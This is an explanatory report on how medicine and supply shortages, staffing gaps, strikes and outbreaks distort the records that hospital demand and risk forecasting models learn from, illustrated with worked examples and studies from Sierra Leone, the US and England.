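Suppose patients need 100 vials of a drug every week and the pharmacy receives 80. Wards use all 80, so recorded use is 80. The model forecasts 80, the pharmacy orders 80, and recorded use is 80 again the next week. The gap between forecast and recorded use is zero every week, so an error monitor, which tests for changes in that gap, doesn't detect the weekly shortage of 20 vials.

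A manufacturing fault that ended months ago may have started the shortage, but the hospital now prolongs it by ordering only what it forecasts.

If need is steady, a safety margin breaks the loop. A pharmacy that orders 10% more than it used last week, from a supplier who can deliver, receives 88 vials, then about 97, then more than 100. The same margin may not be enough when need varies. Suppose need alternates between 80 and 120 vials, and the pharmacy stocks its average recorded use each week, with nothing left over from the week before. A stock of 100 covers the quiet weeks but runs out in the busy ones, so recorded use averages 90. Stocking 90 then lowers the average to 85, and it keeps falling towards 80, which would leave the busy weeks 40 vials short. Even with a permanent 10% margin, recorded use settles at about 89, and the pharmacy falls short by an average of 11 vials a week.

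### Sierra Leone's medicine allocation

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial in a national system exposed to this loop. Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, and its National Medical Supplies Agency sends stock to health facilities once a quarter. Facilities used to base their requests on average consumption over the previous three months, so a clinic that had run out would tend to ask for less next time. Even so, agency officials estimated that about 42% of requests went unfilled, partly because of poor distribution. In one district in early 2022, 10% of the facilities that had previously run out were still short, while 22% of those with stock had more than they needed.

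The team's replacement uses a random forest to predict each facility's demand for each product from past consumption, the time of year, and the facility's type and location. It then uses optimisation to divide the national stock to minimise expected unmet demand. The team trained the forest on data from all facilities together because, at the time of the trial, no combination of facility and product had more than 37 monthly records.

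Those records covered only what patients received, not what they were refused. The team therefore dropped every observation with a stockout from the demand figures used for training, reasoning that consumption equals demand as long as stock lasts. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the places and periods with stockouts differ systematically from the rest, so dropping them creates a covariate shift, and the model may perform worse in use than its test results suggest.

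To counter this, the team added a much simpler model that predicts demand from population alone:

> expected demand = people in the facility's catchment area × share who are women or children × average demand per eligible person

The team estimated the catchment areas from satellite images, travel times and population maps. It generated one artificial training example from this formula for each facility and period, then trained the forest on a weighted mix of real and artificial examples, a technique called a catalytic prior. Where a facility has few usable records, its forecast moves towards the population-based estimate. Stockouts don't affect population counts, but the average demand per person comes from historical records, so some censoring could still affect the estimate. The study's comparison of methods on past data doesn't include a version without the prior, so the prior's contribution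 is unknown.

In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random. It fixed the supply for the other 11 first, so that any gains in the 5 could not come from taking the others' stock. The team measured consumption because nobody records the patients who are turned away. Demand is consumption plus unmet demand, so if need is fixed and facilities don't hand out medicines unnecessarily, each extra unit consumed means one less unit of unmet demand.

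With only five treated districts, an existing difference in trends could look like an effect in a simple comparison. The team used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the 746 comparison facilities so that their combined trend before the trial matches that of the 312 treated facilities. It also weights the earlier quarters, then compares how much each group changed. Consumption in the treated districts was 19% higher than this comparison predicted. Other methods gave similar estimates: 21% from an ordinary difference-in-differences, 21% from comparing nearby facilities on opposite sides of a district border, and 18% from a comparison with 25 products that the system did not allocate.

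The main estimate is fairly solid, though less precise than the study's text implies. The text reports p < 0.01 and the results table p < 0.05, while the estimate and its standard error imply a p-value of about 0.012. The team also standardised consumption to average across products, so the 19% increase is in an index and may not match the increase in packs of medicine. If packs also rose by 19%, and 42% of need had gone unmet before, the unmet share would have fallen to about 31%.

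The gains were largest at hospitals and larger health centres (36%) and at facilities that had run out before (32%). Smaller facilities showed no significant change, and neither did the number of stockouts. The team found no sign in the monthly totals that staff had rationed medicines before stocks ran out. If its imprecise estimates of rationing are taken at face value, the main effect falls to 16%.

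The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from how the system handled stockouts. An earlier test on past data suggested a much larger gain, with 88% less unmet demand than under allocation by three-month averages. But that test used recorded consumption to measure true demand, so it left out the need that went unrecorded during stockouts.

### Blood-culture bottles in 2024

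A blood culture tests for bacteria or fungi in the blood, and staff usually fill a set of two bottles for it. In June 2024 the manufacturer Becton Dickinson announced a shortage of bottles for its BACTEC system, which about half of US laboratories use, according to CDC's *Disruptions in Availability of Becton Dickinson (BD) BACTEC Blood Culture Bottles* (2024). *Turning Crisis into Opportunity* (Green, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 129 of 202 respondents (64%) said that their hospital had limited supplies. The shortage comes close to a natural experiment because supply fell on a known date for reasons unrelated to how ill patients were, and hospitals responded in different ways.

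One hospital cut its blood culture orders by 29.5% within three weeks (Butt and colleagues, in an abstract reproduced in IVTeam's *Dealing with a national blood culture bottle shortage*). Its record system limited patients to two cultures in 24 hours and discouraged early repeats. *Lessons learned from a diagnostic stewardship intervention* (Cohen Yatziv, Mena Lora and colleagues, 2025) reports that the University of Illinois Hospital cut weekly orders by 60%, from 636 to 259. The hospital showed doctors guidance as they placed orders, and it stopped nurses from ordering cultures automatically after an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that cultures help to treat.

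These studies did not test a supply forecast, but the Illinois figures allow a rough calculation. If orders had dropped overnight, an eight-week moving average would have lagged as it does after a drug switch, and its forecasts would have been too high by a total of about 1,700 orders before it caught up. If doctors had later returned to their old habits, the forecasts would have been too low by the same amount.

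Unlike the 20 missing vials, some of the missing orders were for cultures that patients did not need. The death rate among Illinois sepsis patients was 18.65% before the change and 18.78% after it, although the uncertainty range allows for a shift of more than three percentage points either way. Cohen Yatziv and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider keeping some of the restrictions permanently. A hospital that did so would want to base its forecast on the shortage months, while one that lifted every restriction would want to exclude them. Usage may also settle somewhere in between. At two University of Pennsylvania hospitals that limited each patient to one set a day, the average number of cultures per bloodstream infection fell from 5.4 to 2.7, then rose to 4.6 after the limit ended, according to *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture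 restriction* (Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues, 2026).

### What rationed tests do to patient-risk models

Some patient-risk models use a doctor's decision to order a test as an input, because the order reflects suspicion. Rationing changes how much suspicion an order reflects. During a shortage of blood culture bottles at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospitals, the share of cultures that came back positive rose from 8.8% to 12.1% overall, and from 10.2% to 19.5% in the emergency department (Doern, Whitman and colleagues, *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts*, 2025). These figures cover only the first 21 days, and the team later called its conclusions preliminary (*Response to letter from van der Zaag et al*, 2025).

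We can infer how the measured change in positivity would have affected a model. A model that had learned a positivity rate of about 10% for emergency patients with a culture order would have predicted roughly half the actual rate. Its predictions for patients without an order would probably also have been too low, since that group now included people whom doctors would have tested in the spring.

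Positivity moved the other way at an Indian hospital that switched to manually processed bottles and single samples. *Diagnostic disruption during a blood culture bottle shortage* reports that the hospital's rate fell from 7.4% to 2.8%, then rose to 11.1% after the shortage. An analyst who knew only that bottles were scarce could not have predicted the direction of the error.

Infection labels are even more vulnerable to shortages. Many models learn to predict bloodstream infection from past patients and count a patient as infected if a culture was positive, so untested patients count as uninfected. The number of samples also matters. *Short Supply-Driven Modifications to Blood Culture Practice and Their Clinical Impact* cites detection rates of 73.2% with one set of bottles, 93.9% with two and 96.9% with three. At those rates, moving from two sets to one would cause about 21 more of every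 100 infected patients to be counted as uninfected.

Detected bloodstream infections fell in this way in Pennsylvania, from 5.8 per 1,000 patient-days in the year before the one-set limit to 4.1 while it was in force, and rose to 4.8 afterwards. Streptococcal infections fell by 47%, but those from *Staphylococcus aureus* and a close relative fell by only 8%. Ladines-Lim and colleagues think that a single sample still tends to catch infections that put many bacteria into the blood. The rates above are crude, and after adjusting for trends over time, the team found credible and statistically significant declines only for streptococci and for gram-negative rods, the group that includes *E. coli*. Skin bacteria, which often contaminate samples, accounted for part of the overall fall.

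While the limit was in place, a well-calibrated infection model would have appeared to overestimate risk, because fewer of the infections it predicted were confirmed. Retraining on those months would have made it underestimate risk.

Labeling rules can add to the error. At Stanford, a common skin bacterium counts as a true infection only if it grows in at least two sets from the same visit; otherwise the laboratory treats it as contamination. A hospital that applied this rule while allowing only one set per patient would record some true infections as negative.

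Measures of care quality changed in a similar way. US hospitals report how often they complete a required set of sepsis treatment steps, which includes a timely blood culture. *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?* (Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues, 2025) reports that at two Nebraska hospitals the pass rate fell from 51.1% to 41.1% during the shortage, while the share of cases that failed because of cultures rose from 12.3% to 26.8%. The shortage sample was only 112 cases. Reviewers examined all 16 cases without a culture in the three-year study, 12 of them from the shortage, and judged that a positive result might have changed treatment in two. If a model had been trained to predict failed sepsis care, the failure rate in its data would have jumped more because bottles were scarce than because patients were harmed.

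National figures are ambiguous in the same way. CDC's *Current HAI Progress Report* shows a 9% decrease in bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) at US acute-care hospitals in 2024. Better care or fewer blood cultures could have produced that decrease.

A partial record of the rationing exists. In its *Becton Dickinson BACTEC Blood Culture Media Bottles Shortage Impact Questionnaire*, CDC asked hospitals for the months in which they started and stopped each measure, such as a single-set limit. A modeller could use those dates to mark the affected months. But the questionnaire opened only on 14 December 2024, according to *NHSN Questionnaire on Supply Disruption of Blood Culture Media Bottles* from the infection-control association APIC, so hospitals answered about six months after the shortage began.

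### A model tested across the shortage

*Cultryx* (Marshall, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It describes a model built at Stanford to identify emergency patients who could safely go without a blood culture. The model predicts infection from 36 inputs, including temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. The team trained it on visits from 2015 to 2022, set its thresholds on visits from 2023, and tested it on 15,144 visits from 2024 and 2025. *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions* (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanford restricted cultures shortly after the shortage began, so the test period includes a known change in ordering.

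The model held up well, with an AUROC of 0.810. A threshold intended to catch 95% of infections caught 96% and marked 26.2% of visits as low-risk enough to skip the culture.

However, the study reports one result for both years together, so months with normal ordering could mask a decline during the restrictions. The data also include only patients who had a culture ordered, so the test leaves out anyone, infected or not, who went without one because of the shortage. Those patients matter most for judging how rationing affects a model. Nationally, affected facilities took 27.4% fewer cultures and detected 15.3% fewer bloodstream infections, according to a study by Lutgring and colleagues that Marshall and colleagues cite. Some of the undetected infections were presumably in patients who went without a culture because of the shortage.

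### Intravenous fluids after two hurricanes

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene damaged a Baxter factory in North Carolina that supplied about 60% of US intravenous fluids, according to *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*. *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* describes how Baxter then rationed its reduced supply partly by each hospital's past orders. This can make the supplier part of the forecasting loop. A hospital that had ordered too little because of a low forecast would tend to get a smaller share, and its records would then show the reduced deliveries as low use.

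*Disruption of normal saline supply chain due to a disaster* covers an earlier hurricane, Maria in 2017. It reports that the number of small fluid bags supplied to the operating rooms of two hospitals in a large US system fell from 1,652 in October to zero in November, and remained well below normal until the following June. The study calls these figures demand, although staff still had patients to treat and used alternatives. A forecast that repeated the figure from the same month of the previous year would have predicted zero bags for November 2018.

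Substitutions made during a shortage also distort the records of other products. Many intravenous antibiotics need a small bag of fluid, so hospitals short of bags may give antibiotics by mouth instead. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Intravenous Fluid Shortage*, examined this shift at 39 hospitals after Hurricane Helene. A forecaster who tracked only antibiotics would see tablet use rise and have no reason to connect it with a flooded fluid factory.

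### Recovering demand from censored records

Analysts have three main ways to deal with censored data: drop the affected periods, estimate the lost demand, or record the requests that went unmet. The example in which need alternates between 80 and 120 vials shows how much the choice matters. True need averages 100 vials, and the pharmacy starts each week with 100.

| Method | Estimated weekly need | Assumption |
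|---|---|---|
| Use the record unchanged | 90 | Stock never limited use |
| Drop weeks with a stockout | 80 | The remaining weeks are typical |
| Extrapolate from the day stock ran out | 100 | Need continued at the same daily rate |
| Add unmet requests to recorded use | 100 | Staff request what patients need, once |

Dropping the stockout weeks gives the worst answer here because it removes the weeks of high need. It would work if random delivery delays caused the stockouts. It can also work when the model's inputs explain the high demand. For example, if demand for malaria drugs rises in the rainy season, a model can learn the rise from clinics that had enough stock and apply it to those that ran out. Chung and colleagues make this possible by pooling facilities. But if high demand causes stockouts for reasons the inputs don't capture, the remaining data understate need even for identical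 inputs, and the problem goes beyond covariate shift. A population-based prior may reduce that error, but it doesn't show how large the error was.

Analysts can instead estimate lost demand from the stockout weeks. In a busy week, 100 vials last about 5.8 days, which scales up to 120 over seven days. This calculation fails if wards take extra vials when they see the shelf emptying, or hold back to make the last ones go further. With only weekly totals, a statistician can treat need in each stockout week as at least 100 and fit a probability distribution to these lower bounds and the complete weeks together. The result then depends on the assumed shape of the distribution above 100, where there are no observations. If stock runs out every week, as in the example of 80 vials supplied against a need of 100, the totals are equally consistent with a need of 100 or 500. Estimating need then requires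 outside information, such as records from before the shortage or from a better-supplied hospital.

Recording unmet requests avoids much of this guesswork, provided requests reflect need. In Sierra Leone, requests were based on past consumption, so they were censored too. Requests can also overstate need, as when a ward asks again the next day for the same vial and the log counts it twice. When the ordering system enforces the ration, there may be no request to record. A Pennsylvania doctor who knew the system allowed one set of bottles a day had little reason to try to order a second.

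Dropping or correcting the affected periods also requires identifying them, and successful rationing makes that hard. *Leveraging the electronic health records* describes how ECU Health, a North Carolina hospital system, tracked its use and stock of culture bottles every day and reported no critical shortages, which it achieved by restricting orders. A filter that searched its data for stockouts would have kept the rationed months and treated their recorded use as normal demand.

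## Staffing gaps

Staff shortages change the data used in forecasts in three ways. First, some beds stand empty because nobody can cover them, so admissions and supply use fall even though need does not. Second, care slows down, so patients wait longer for a bed, a test or discharge. Third, the remaining nurses may record observations, stock counts and returned drugs less often or hours late. Researchers have measured the first two effects in hospitals, but the effect on forecasting models is mostly inferred. The best-documented case covers the disruption of the pandemic as a whole, of which staffing was only one part.

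### Staffed and nominal beds

A ward's nominal beds are all the beds it physically has, while its staffed beds are the ones it has the people to run. *Systemic solutions to emergency department boarding* points out that these people include doctors, support staff and cleaners as well as nurses.

Suppose a ward has 30 nominal beds, and on any day 27 patients need one. Each patient in a bed uses four saline syringes a day. Then several nurses leave, and the ward can staff only 24 beds.

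| | Fully staffed | Six beds unstaffed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal beds | 30 | 30 |
| Staffed beds | 30 | 24 |
| Patients who need a bed | 27 | 27 |
| Patients in a bed | 27 | 24 |
| Occupancy of nominal beds | 90% | 80% |
| Occupancy of staffed beds | 90% | 100% |
| Syringes used per day | 108 | 96 |

If the hospital's data include only nominal beds, the ward now seems quieter, and a bed-planning model will count six free beds when there are none.

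The supply forecast can be too high or too low. A rule that multiplies nominal beds by the usual 90% occupancy still orders 108 syringes a day, 12 more than the ward uses. An eight-week moving average of recorded use falls to 96, which is correct while the beds stay closed. After the ward reopens them, the average is 84 syringes short in the first week and 378 short in total over eight weeks. If the three patients without a bed wait in the emergency department during the closure, their syringes come out of its stock, so its use rises although no more patients have arrived.

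Losing staffed beds lowers recorded use only when fewer beds remain than patients need. That has not happened in the United States overall. In *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage*, Leuchter, Delarmente and colleagues (2025) report that the country had an average of 802,000 staffed beds in 2009–2019 and 674,000 in the year to April 2024. The average daily number of patients in them barely changed, from 512,000 to 508,000, so occupancy rose from 63.9% to 75.3%. A planner still dividing by the old number of beds would have calculated 63% and missed the rise. A supply forecast based on patient numbers would have needed little correction, although the number of empty staffed beds had fallen from 290,000 to 167,000.

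Occupancy varied widely by state, from 43% in Wyoming to 88% in Rhode Island, so a similar loss of staff would cut admissions much sooner in Rhode Island. The size of the national decline is a little uncertain because the earlier figures come from the American Hospital Association and the later ones from compulsory reports to the government. Leuchter and colleagues leave open how much of the decline reflects a tight labour market and how much hospital closures. They projected future occupancy based on an ageing population and did not test any hospital's forecasting model.

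### Longer stays

Delays change the number of beds a hospital needs even if admissions stay the same. The average number of occupied beds equals daily admissions multiplied by the average length of stay in days. In England, the average stay of a patient admitted through the emergency department rose from 7.3 days in 2019–20 to 8.1 days in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). A hospital that admits ten such patients a day needs 73 beds at the old figure and 81 at the new one. A model that predicts admissions perfectly but uses the old length of stay will underestimate the need by eight beds.

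Missing staff are only one possible cause of longer stays. Between March 2021 and March 2025, the number of hospital doctors in England's emergency departments rose by 34% and the number of nurses by 23%, but those figures do not show whether the wards had enough staff. NHS England thinks hospitals may now send simpler cases elsewhere, leaving patients who need longer stays, but it has no data to show this.

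The national data would not settle the question either. In 2025–26, 14.2% of stays involved a delay after the patient was well enough to leave. Until 2020, hospitals had to give a reason for every delayed discharge. Now the data include reasons only for patients who have been in hospital for seven days or more. If a patient on a four-day stay waits an extra night because no pharmacist is free to prepare their medicines, the data show the longer stay but not the reason for it.

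### The admission forecaster at University College London Hospitals

One forecaster already in daily use has a separate component for delays. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, built it for University College London Hospitals (UCLH), whose bed managers wanted to know four times a day how many emergency patients would need a bed in the next four and eight hours. It works in seven steps:

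1. Retrieve the latest records of every patient in the emergency department.
2. Estimate each patient's probability of admission. The team trained 12 models for this, each for patients who had been in the department for a different length of time.
3. Combine the probabilities into a distribution for the number of these patients whom the hospital will eventually admit.
4. Estimate each patient's chance of admission within the next four or eight hours, using a survival curve, which gives the share of past patients still waiting after each length of time.
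5. Combine these chances into a distribution for admissions within the four or eight hours.
6. Estimate how many people who have not yet arrived will also need a bed in that time, from the time of day, the season and whether it is a weekend.
7. Combine the results of steps 5 and 6 into a distribution for the total.

The fourth step is the most exposed to staff shortages. Suppose ten patients each have a 60% chance of admission, so the hospital should expect to admit six. If 80% of admissions normally happen within eight hours, the forecast for that period is 4.8 beds. If short-handed wards take longer to accept patients and only half the admissions happen within eight hours, the forecast should be 3 beds, even though each patient's chance of eventual admission is unchanged.

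King and colleagues first tested the forecaster on 97 days, from December 2019 to the arrival of the pandemic in March 2020. Its forecasts of admissions in the eight hours after 4 p.m. were off by 4.0 on average, or 17%. The hospital's usual method, a six-week average of daily admissions, was off by 6.5, or 32%. Even then, the forecaster's predictions were slightly low because admissions happened faster than the survival curve in the fourth step implied.

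The pandemic disrupted the timing much more. Attendances collapsed in late March 2020 and staff processed patients quickly. As attendances recovered, the department grew busier and slower to admit. The team therefore changed the fourth step to use only waiting times from the previous six weeks. With this change, and with models trained on pandemic data, the average error was 4.2 admissions, or 30%, compared with 4.9, or 33%, for the usual method. The forecaster's advantage shrank from 2.5 admissions to 0.7. The percentage error rose much more than the absolute error, probably because the hospital was admitting fewer patients in each eight-hour period, so an error of four admissions was a larger share of the total.

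These are measured errors of a real forecasting system, but they do not isolate the effect of staffing. The pandemic also changed who came to the hospital, what was wrong with them and where they went next. The team had also retrained the models, so the figures do not show how large the errors would have been without retraining.

A second operational change affected the probabilities of admission. In late 2020 UCLH opened a same-day emergency care service, which treats some patients without an overnight stay who might previously have gone to a ward. A patient with the same age, symptoms and test results could now have a lower chance of admission, which is a concept shift. The team tested a separate set of models trained only on visits from 17 November 2020 onwards. The most useful inputs and the models' performance were much the same as before, but the team chose this later training period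 for the live tool because the service had changed how the department worked. The data for this test covered only eight months, though, and King and colleagues say a model should ideally learn from more than one full year.

The tool still runs daily at UCLH, according to *1. Introducing our users*, by UCL's Clinical Operational Research Unit (CORU). It now forecasts by specialty and gives the number of beds that patients will need with at least 70% and 90% probability. King, Gillham and colleagues (2025) published the method as free software in *patientflow*. King is helping other hospitals in the UK and Sweden adopt it, according to Convenzis' *Speaker profiles*.

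The treatment of waiting times has changed again, more fundamentally. According to UCL CORU's *4a. Specify requirements for emergency demand prediction*, the forecasts now assume that the emergency department is meeting its four-hour target, for example by admitting or discharging 80% of patients within four hours of arrival. Bed managers asked for this change. UCL CORU's *4c. Predict emergency demand* keeps the curves based on past waiting times only as a legacy option.

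The new forecast estimates how many beds patients would need if the department moved them on time, so a staff shortage that slows admissions no longer lowers it. But recorded admissions are no longer a fair test of its accuracy. If the forecast is 12 beds and the hospital admits nine patients, the difference may be a modelling error, or three patients may still be waiting in the emergency department. Only 60.9% of patients in England's major emergency departments left within four hours in 2025–26, so at a typical hospital the gap would often reflect real delay. The assumption that patients move on time doesn't protect the second step. If doctors admit fewer patients because wards are short of staff, the next retraining will build those lower rates into the models.

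### Doctors' strikes in England

Strikes remove known groups of staff on known dates, so their effects are easier to measure than those of everyday shortages. Nurses, paramedics, consultants (the most senior hospital doctors) and resident doctors (qualified doctors below that level) held 27 strikes in England between December 2022 and July 2024, covering 78 days. Resident doctors struck for another 21 days between July 2025 and June 2026, when they accepted a pay deal, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Resident doctors agree deal with Government to end strikes* (2026).

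Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024*, studied 3.9 million visits to 20 major emergency departments during the first of these two periods. They adjusted the change in patients' time in the department for age, urgency, main complaint, time of day and similar factors. The last column below is unadjusted and shows the ratio of planned-care patients in beds to each hospital's average for the same day and hour.

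| Staff on strike | Change in time in the emergency department | Planned-care patients in beds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 |
| Resident doctors | −12.6% | 0.85 |
| Consultants | −5.6% | 0.84 |
| Both groups of doctors | +7.2% | 0.82 |
| Paramedics | −4.5% | 0.98 |
| Nurses | −1.7% (not significant) | 0.92 |

The department slowed down when both groups of doctors went on strike together, but not when only one did. When one group walked out, the other could cover for it. Hospitals also prepared by postponing operations and discharging patients who were fit to leave. Everyday shortages rarely come with that much planning, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens when a ward is three nurses short.

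The cause of the faster flow is in dispute. *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments* (Garner, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2025) examined two emergency departments in north-west England. At the larger one, admitted patients spent a median of 13 hours in the department on strike days and 18 hours on other days, although attendances did not differ significantly. Garner and colleagues suggest that postponing planned care freed beds. Wyatt and colleagues measured bed use directly and found that the fall in planned-care patients did not explain the shorter times. A fall in emergency inpatients explained about 10% of the effect during resident doctors' strikes and 53% during consultants' strikes. Their evidence is more direct, but their checks show that an unmeasured factor could overturn these percentages, and most of the effect of the residents' strikes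 remains unexplained.

Neither study tested a forecasting model, so the effects on forecasts described here are inferred. During a residents' strike, a tool like the 2022 version of the UCLH forecaster would have underestimated admissions in the next eight hours, because patients were moving faster than its survival curve implied. A drop in patients' odds of admission would have partly offset this error. The odds fell by 3.7% during these strikes, or roughly one fewer admission per 100 patients.

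Updating the curve every night from the last six weeks of data would barely have helped. On the first morning of a strike, the window contains no strike days. After a five-day strike ends, strike days make up 12% of the window, even though they no longer reflect current staffing. A rolling estimate suits conditions that change gradually over weeks, as they did during the pandemic.

The swing is larger for supply forecasts. During resident doctors' strikes, hospitals had about 17% fewer planned-care patients in beds than on ordinary days. If surgical pack use fell in proportion, a hospital that normally used 100 packs a day would use 83, then need extra when it caught up on postponed operations. A model without strike dates would treat the dip and the rebound as ordinary variation in demand.

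### Nursing records as model inputs

Many models use how often staff record something as a separate input. The UCLH forecaster uses the number of observations recorded for each patient and the number of times nurses have checked the patient's skin for pressure damage. These counts were among its more useful inputs later in a visit. King and colleagues presume that frequent entries reflect sustained attention to sicker patients. A patient in the waiting room may have no observations at all, which is also informative.

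The CONCERN model looks for signs in nursing records that a nurse is worried about a patient (*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*). Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, and their records show it, for example in comments beside routine measurements. Doctors rarely read these comments. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out a randomised trial of a warning system based on the model.

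Such inputs depend on nurses having time to record them. Suppose an admission model adds 0.1 to a patient's log-odds for every set of observations, and a patient with 12 sets has a 50% chance of admission. If nurses on a short-staffed shift record only six sets for an otherwise identical patient, the prediction falls to 35%, and the forecast for 40 such patients drops from 20 beds to 14. A model that relies on nurses' written concerns could fail similarly, since a worried nurse with twice the usual number of patients may skip the comment that would have triggered the warning.

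The error could also go the other way. If nurses skip routine checks on stable patients but keep checking the sickest, each remaining entry becomes a stronger sign of illness than it was in the training data, as blood culture orders did when bottles were rationed. The size and direction of the effect are therefore guesses until someone compares a model's errors on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts.

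Late stock entries do more predictable damage. The pharmacy that uses 10 vials a day, waits five days for delivery and reorders at 70 vials has a safety stock of 20. If withdrawals reach the stock record two days late, only 50 vials are left when the system places its order. Those 50 last just until the delivery arrives, so the safety stock is gone even though demand hasn't changed. With a three-day delay, the pharmacy has no vials on the last day before the delivery. By contrast, until staff enter returned vials, the record shows too little stock and too much use, so the forecast is too high.

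### Would rota data solve the problem?

Adding staffing levels to the model's inputs would work in the ward example. A model trained on data from the ward with both 24 and 30 staffed beds could learn to forecast 96 syringes for 24 beds and 108 for 30. But it would still predict only how many syringes the ward uses. To plan for all 27 patients who need a bed, the hospital would also have to count those waiting elsewhere.

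A rota is a weak substitute for the number of staffed beds because it lists who should come to work, and may not show who called in sick or moved to another ward during a shift. Strike plans are no more reliable. LBC's *Resident doctors call off strikes after new offer from government* reports that resident doctors called off a five-day walkout in June 2026 on the Saturday evening before its Monday start. A model using the announced dates would have forecast the effects of a strike that never took place, unless somebody corrected the calendar over the weekend. Even deleting the strike might not have fully corrected the forecast, because hospitals might already have postponed operations.

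Headcount also leaves out which staff are missing and how the hospital responds. In the strike data, emergency department times were shorter when one group of doctors was absent and longer when both were. A model that uses only the number of absent doctors, with the same effect for each, cannot represent that reversal. At UCLH, bed managers who expect a shortage can open temporary beds and find staff for them, so capacity can change within hours of the forecast.

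This kind of response can also mislead a model during training. If managers call in extra nurses whenever they expect a busy day, the historical data will show more nurses on days with more patients. A model could then learn that fewer nurses mean lower demand, and on a day when half the nurses are off sick, it would forecast few patients.

A daily count of staffed beds on each ward avoids some of these problems because it already reflects sickness, temporary cover and missing cleaners. Some hospitals have most of what they need to keep one. The National Audit Office visited a higher-performing hospital whose record system showed staff across the site the availability of beds and the status of other resources. But a hospital can only use a live display to train a forecasting model if it also saves the past values, and a forecast for three weeks ahead would still need someone to estimate how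 many beds the ward can staff by then.

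## Outbreaks

An outbreak changes how many patients arrive, which patients come, which other care the hospital postpones, and how staff assess and treat people. Much of this can happen before the disease has a code or patients have a confirmed test. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* simulates a flu epidemic by changing only the number of arrivals. Arrivals in two groups of patients climb to about 37% above normal and then fall back, and bed-request rules tuned to ordinary conditions work broadly as well as before.

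### How an outbreak changes the data

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, followed these changes at Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained a model on 40,309 emergency visits to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient, using details available at the first assessment. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, far fewer people walked in, and visits for wounds and head injuries dropped. The remaining patients were older on average and more likely to need admission. Staff also measured vital signs in a larger share of patients, because the hospital used these measurements to judge the risk of COVID-19.

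COVID-19 was hard to find in the records because the department's system initially had no category for it. Staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put specific signs, such as low blood oxygen, in a secondary field. The hospital later added a category, but a model trained before then would treat the new category as missing information.

The model ranked patients only slightly less well after the lockdown began, with an AUROC of 0.826 on 4,726 visits, compared with 0.856 on 37,367 visits before it. Average precision, which summarises how many of the patients flagged for admission are actually admitted, rose because a larger share of all patients now needed a bed. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model raised false alarms for a larger share of the patients who went home than it had before. False alarms take up staff time when staff are busiest, and clinicians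 in Michigan switched off a sepsis alert early in the pandemic.

A bed forecast can be far off when an outbreak changes the admission rate as well as the number of visits. Suppose an emergency department normally sees 200 patients a day and admits 30% of them, so it needs 60 beds. An epidemic then keeps half the patients away, but 50% of the rest need admission, so the department needs 50 beds. A planner who knew the new number of visits but applied the old admission rate would prepare only 30.

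### Epidemics outside the hospital and outbreaks inside it

A community epidemic sends a hospital more patients with the disease, but an outbreak inside the hospital can reduce admissions because staff often close the affected ward to new patients. Visitors may also have to stay away. In November 2026, University Hospital Galway in Ireland urged the public not to visit while it dealt with norovirus, a very contagious stomach bug, according to the Tuam Herald's *Winter bug outbreak at Galway hospital* (2026).

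Suppose norovirus reaches a 30-bed ward with 27 patients. Two are already in isolation, and staff use 20 disposable gowns a day for each, or 40 in total. The ward stops admitting, and seven patients go home over the next few days. Staff now wear gowns for all 20 remaining patients and use 400 a day. A model that multiplies the number of patients by past use per patient would lower its forecast from 40 gowns a day to 30. The bed count would show ten empty beds that the hospital could not fill. If the outbreak lasts a week, an eight-week moving average will afterwards forecast 85 gowns a day, about twice the normal need, until that week drops out of the window.

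Drug use can also rise faster than the number of cases. If one patient in a six-bed bay has flu, the hospital may treat that patient with an antiviral and give the other five a preventive course. The pharmacy then dispenses six courses for one confirmed case.

Regional infection figures can miss an outbreak on a single ward. tv3.lt's *Dėl plintančių infekcijų* reports that a Lithuanian hospital restricted visits in late 2026 and required protective equipment for the few visitors it still allowed. Rokiškis hospital had already banned visits to one ward after respiratory infections increased there. Yet no municipality in the country had reached the epidemic threshold, and the national rate of flu, COVID-19 and other upper respiratory infections was 25% lower than a year earlier. A supply model using the national rate would have forecast a quieter week than the same week a year earlier.

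### Forecast errors during the COVID-19 pandemic

The best measurements of damage to forecasts date from 2020 to 2023. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods at four American emergency departments with about 250,000 visits a year in total. All four methods were forms of exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones and can follow a trend and a seasonal pattern.

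The forecasts of monthly visits were off by an average of 3.88% in the 23 months before the pandemic and 15.21% in the 25 months from February 2020. In the following 14 months, up to April 2023, the average error was 6.45%, still well above its pre-pandemic level. The children's department had the largest errors, at 6.42%, 25.18% and 12.34% in the three periods.

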